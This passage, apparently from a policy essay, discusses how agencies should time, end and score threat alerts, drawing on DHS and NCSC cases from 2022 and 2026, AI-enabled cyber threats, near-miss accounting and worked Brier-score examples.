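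The system did badly in its next test, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Two weeks later, Salon (2026) reported that there was still no current advisory. A message on the website attributed the lack of updates since 17 February to a lapse in government funding (HSToday, *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway*, 2026). By June, a state bulletin had recorded 14 threats and attacks since the war began, including a deadly shooting (ABC News, *Iran and proxies have carried out or threatened 14 attacks*, 2026).

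Expiry dates stopped DHS from leaving an alert in place indefinitely. But an alert may lapse because the danger has passed, because officials forgot to renew it, or because the office has no money, and in March 2026 a visitor to the website couldn't tell which. DHS had planned to announce cancellations in the same way as the original alerts, and an agency should announce expiries that way too. A closing notice could be two sentences long: "The attacks we warned of on 1 March have stopped, and this alert ends today. Keep the second login step, but you can end the night shifts."

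Agencies can also make alerts harder to renew by requiring new evidence each time and having someone other than the official who issued the alert decide. After two renewals, they should ask whether the danger is temporary.

### Heightened threat in Britain, 2022

The NCSC faced that question after Russia invaded Ukraine. In January 2022, shortly before the invasion, it had asked all British organisations to strengthen their defences, although it wasn't aware of any specific threat to them. The requests, listed in the NI Cyber Security Centre's *Actions to take when the cyber threat is heightened*, included installing updates, adding a second login step and checking that backups worked.

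By July 2022, Russia had attacked Ukrainian networks repeatedly, but no severe attack had hit Britain. In *Preparing for the long haul*, an NCSC blog post, Quallo-Wright (2022) nevertheless told organisations to keep their stronger defences. The NCSC's new guidance, summarised in Business Wales' *Avoiding staff burnout during an extended cyber threat*, divided a long period of heightened threat into two phases. In the acute phase, organisations strengthen their defences and fix weaknesses. In the protracted phase, they maintain those defences without exhausting their staff, for example by sharing out work and making sure people take breaks. Quallo-Wright warned that tired staff make mistakes, so an alert that lasts too long can make an organisation less safe.

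The NCSC thought the threat might eventually fall but was unlikely to return to its old baseline, so its long-term advice was to improve security permanently. This is more useful than renewing a bulletin every six months, because a company can plan for a permanent change. But the NCSC gave no date or condition for ending the heightened period. Organisations should also take most of the requested actions in any year, so it isn't clear what a company could have stopped doing if the NCSC had declared the period over.

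How long a threat lasts also affects which protection is cheapest. Suppose the company in the cost-loss example can get the same protection by rebuilding its network for 20 million or by running emergency measures at 2 million a week. Emergency measures are cheaper if the danger lasts less than ten weeks, and rebuilding at the start is cheaper if it lasts longer. An agency's first warning should therefore include its best guess, however rough, of how long the danger will last.

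### Permanent and temporary changes in AI-enabled threats

The abilities of frontier models seldom decline. A developer can withdraw a closed model or improve its safeguards, but nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model. An agency that raises an alert level because of a new ability, and promises to lower the level when that ability disappears, will probably never lower it.

Other parts of a threat can shrink. Criminals may give up a method or go to prison, and defenders can fix the weakness that the method exploits. An alert suits these temporary dangers, but governments should address permanent ones through standing requirements such as security standards, contracts and patching deadlines.

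| Change | Can it reverse? | Suitable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An open-weight model becomes as good at hacking as the best closed ones | Hardly ever | Shorter patching deadlines for everyone |
| A discovery weakens encryption in common use | No | A dated timetable for replacing it |
| Criminals use one tool to attack customer portals | Yes | A 30-day alert to organisations with such portals |
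| Users find a way past a closed model's safeguards | Yes, if the developer repairs them | An alert that ends when testers confirm the repair |

Some events involve both temporary and lasting changes. When CISA warned in November 2026 about programs that automate cyberattacks, the campaigns it described were temporary, but the programs will remain available. When the campaigns end, an agency could let the alert lapse and add the most useful measures to its permanent rules.

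An agency that keeps adding threats to the baseline could hide a gradual rise in the overall threat, just as it could by repeatedly raising its standard for an alert. It can avoid this by publishing the same measures of the baseline every year, such as the number of attacks it confirmed and the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack.

ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a DHS spokesperson said the country faced a "heightened" terrorist threat, and that terrorists were experimenting with generative AI to explore ways of using explosives and biological agents. Officials had used "heightened" for most of the previous five years, so a hospital or a chemical supplier couldn't tell from the word whether anything had changed that month.

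### Giving credit for near misses

When an alert expires, the agency should check whether it was right. The two-by-two table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences is a good start, but it counts a warning that was nearly right the same as one that was completely wrong. Barnes and colleagues proposed a finer scheme in *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), the paper whose confusion of false alarm rate and false alarm ratio they later corrected. The scheme treats accuracy as a matter of degree, with close calls between clear hits and clear false alarms. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, for example, the forecasters were right about the storm and slightly wrong about its path.

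Suppose a cyber agency issues ten alerts. Two are followed by the expected attack and five by nothing. In the other three, criminals attack a neighbouring industry, strike a week after the alert expires, or get into a network but leave before doing damage. Under the two-by-two table, the agency has eight false alarms out of ten. If it counts near misses separately, it has two hits, three near misses and five false alarms. The second record is more informative because it suggests that the agency can detect preparations for an attack but needs to predict the target and date better.

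The agency must define a near miss before it issues the alert. Companies are attacked almost every day, so an official who chooses the definition afterwards can almost always find an attack that was close enough. A reasonable rule might count an attack that used the predicted method against a related industry, or one that hit the predicted target up to 14 days late. The agency should also publish a strict score that doesn't count near misses as correct, because a company that paid for two weeks of protection and was attacked in the third week got little benefit from the alert.

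### When nothing happens after a warning

Quallo-Wright suggested that the lack of successful attacks on Britain "may be evidence" that the additional defences were working. That is possible, but officials could say the same after any quiet period, and they could also say that an attack proved the warning right. Shapiro and Cohen note the same difficulty with terrorism alerts.

To tell a successful alert from a false alarm, an agency needs to know whether recipients acted on it and whether attackers tried anything. It can often check whether recipients acted by scanning the internet for systems that still have the flaw the alert warned about. To find out whether attackers tried, it can ask organisations for records of blocked attacks, or set up decoy systems and watch who tries to break in.

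| | Most recipients acted | Few recipients acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Attackers tried and mostly failed** | The warning probably helped | Something else stopped the attacks |
| **Attackers didn't try** | Unclear, since the defences may have put them off | Probably a false alarm |

Suppose an agency warns 1,000 firms about a flaw, and scans a week later show that 700 have installed the update. Over the next month, criminals break into 30 (10%) of the other 300 firms. They break into none of the 700, although 68 of them recorded attempts to use the flaw. Without the update, about 10% of the 700 would presumably have been victims too, so it prevented roughly 70 break-ins. The 68 blocked attempts support that estimate.

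The warning accounts for only some of the prevented break-ins. If 200 of the 700 firms would have updated anyway, it prevented about 50. The agency could estimate the warning's effect by sending it to a random part of the list a few days before the rest, as long as the flaw isn't urgent. Firms that update quickly may also have better security in general, in which case even 50 is too high. The blocked attempts help address this doubt because they show that criminals did try this flaw against firms that had fixed it.

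An agency should arrange to collect this evidence when it issues the warning. Many companies delete their security records after a few months, and a scan made at the end can't show how many systems had the flaw at the beginning.

### The Brier score

A warning with a probability needs a different kind of score. An agency that gave a 70% chance of attack wasn't simply right or wrong, whatever happened. The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far forecasts were from what happened. Let *f* be the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over *N* forecasts:

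Brier score = (1/*N*) × the sum of (*f* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The forecasts below are invented, as if made on 15 April 2026, but the outcomes are real.

| Forecast | *f* | *o* | (*f* − *o*)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The NCSC will report a rise in AI-assisted attacks by 31 October 2026 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| The NCSC will report such a rise by 30 November 2026 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
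| CISA will report AI-assisted attacks on US federal agencies by 30 November 2026 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The three squares add up to 0.65, so the score is about 0.22. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did only slightly better than guessing. Most of the error came from the first forecast, although the NCSC's announcement came just 24 days after the deadline. The second forecast gave the forecaster credit for expecting the rise soon afterwards. Forecasting the same event for several dates is therefore a simple way to reward being nearly right about the timing.

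A bolder forecaster who gave 90% to all three would have scored 0.28, worse than the coin, despite being right about two of them. Squaring the errors penalizes overconfidence heavily and makes honesty the best strategy. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

Three forecasts are far too few to judge an agency, particularly when two concern the same event. Raw scores can also mislead when events are rare. In the invented record with attacks in 20 of 1,000 weeks, an agency that forecast a 2% chance every week would score 0.0196, which looks excellent even though its forecasts would not show which weeks were dangerous. If the agency instead forecast 14% in the weeks when it warned and 0.5% in the others, it would score 0.0177, about a tenth better. An agency should therefore publish its improvement over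 a constant forecast as well as its raw score.

### What "months, not years" would need

Nobody could calculate a Brier score for the Five Eyes agencies' timeframe of "months, not years", because the score requires a named event, a date, a probability and a test of whether the event happened.

If the agencies meant that advanced hacking abilities would become widely available, they could have written, "There is a 75% chance that by 22 June 2027 an open-weight model will take over the simulated network The Last Ones in at least 6 of 10 attempts." AISI already runs that test and could announce the result. A forecast that companies would suffer more break-ins would be more relevant to a company director but much harder to score, because it would require a survey of companies and a practical way for victims to identify AI's role.

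"Months" could also mean anything from two months to nearly two years. The agencies could have covered that range by giving a 40% chance that an open-weight model would pass the test by 22 December 2026, 75% by 22 June 2027 and 95% by 22 June 2028. If a model passed in March 2027, it would have missed the first date and met the other two, for an average score of 0.075. If no model passed until 2029, the score would be 0.54. "Months, not years" would clearly have been wrong by then, but without a named event the agencies could still claim they had meant something else.

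Publishing some forecasts immediately would reveal too much about what an agency knows. The agency could instead give these forecasts to an auditor or a parliamentary committee on the day it makes them, and publish them when the alert expires. Officials could then keep their sources secret during the alert, but they couldn't change the forecast after learning the result.
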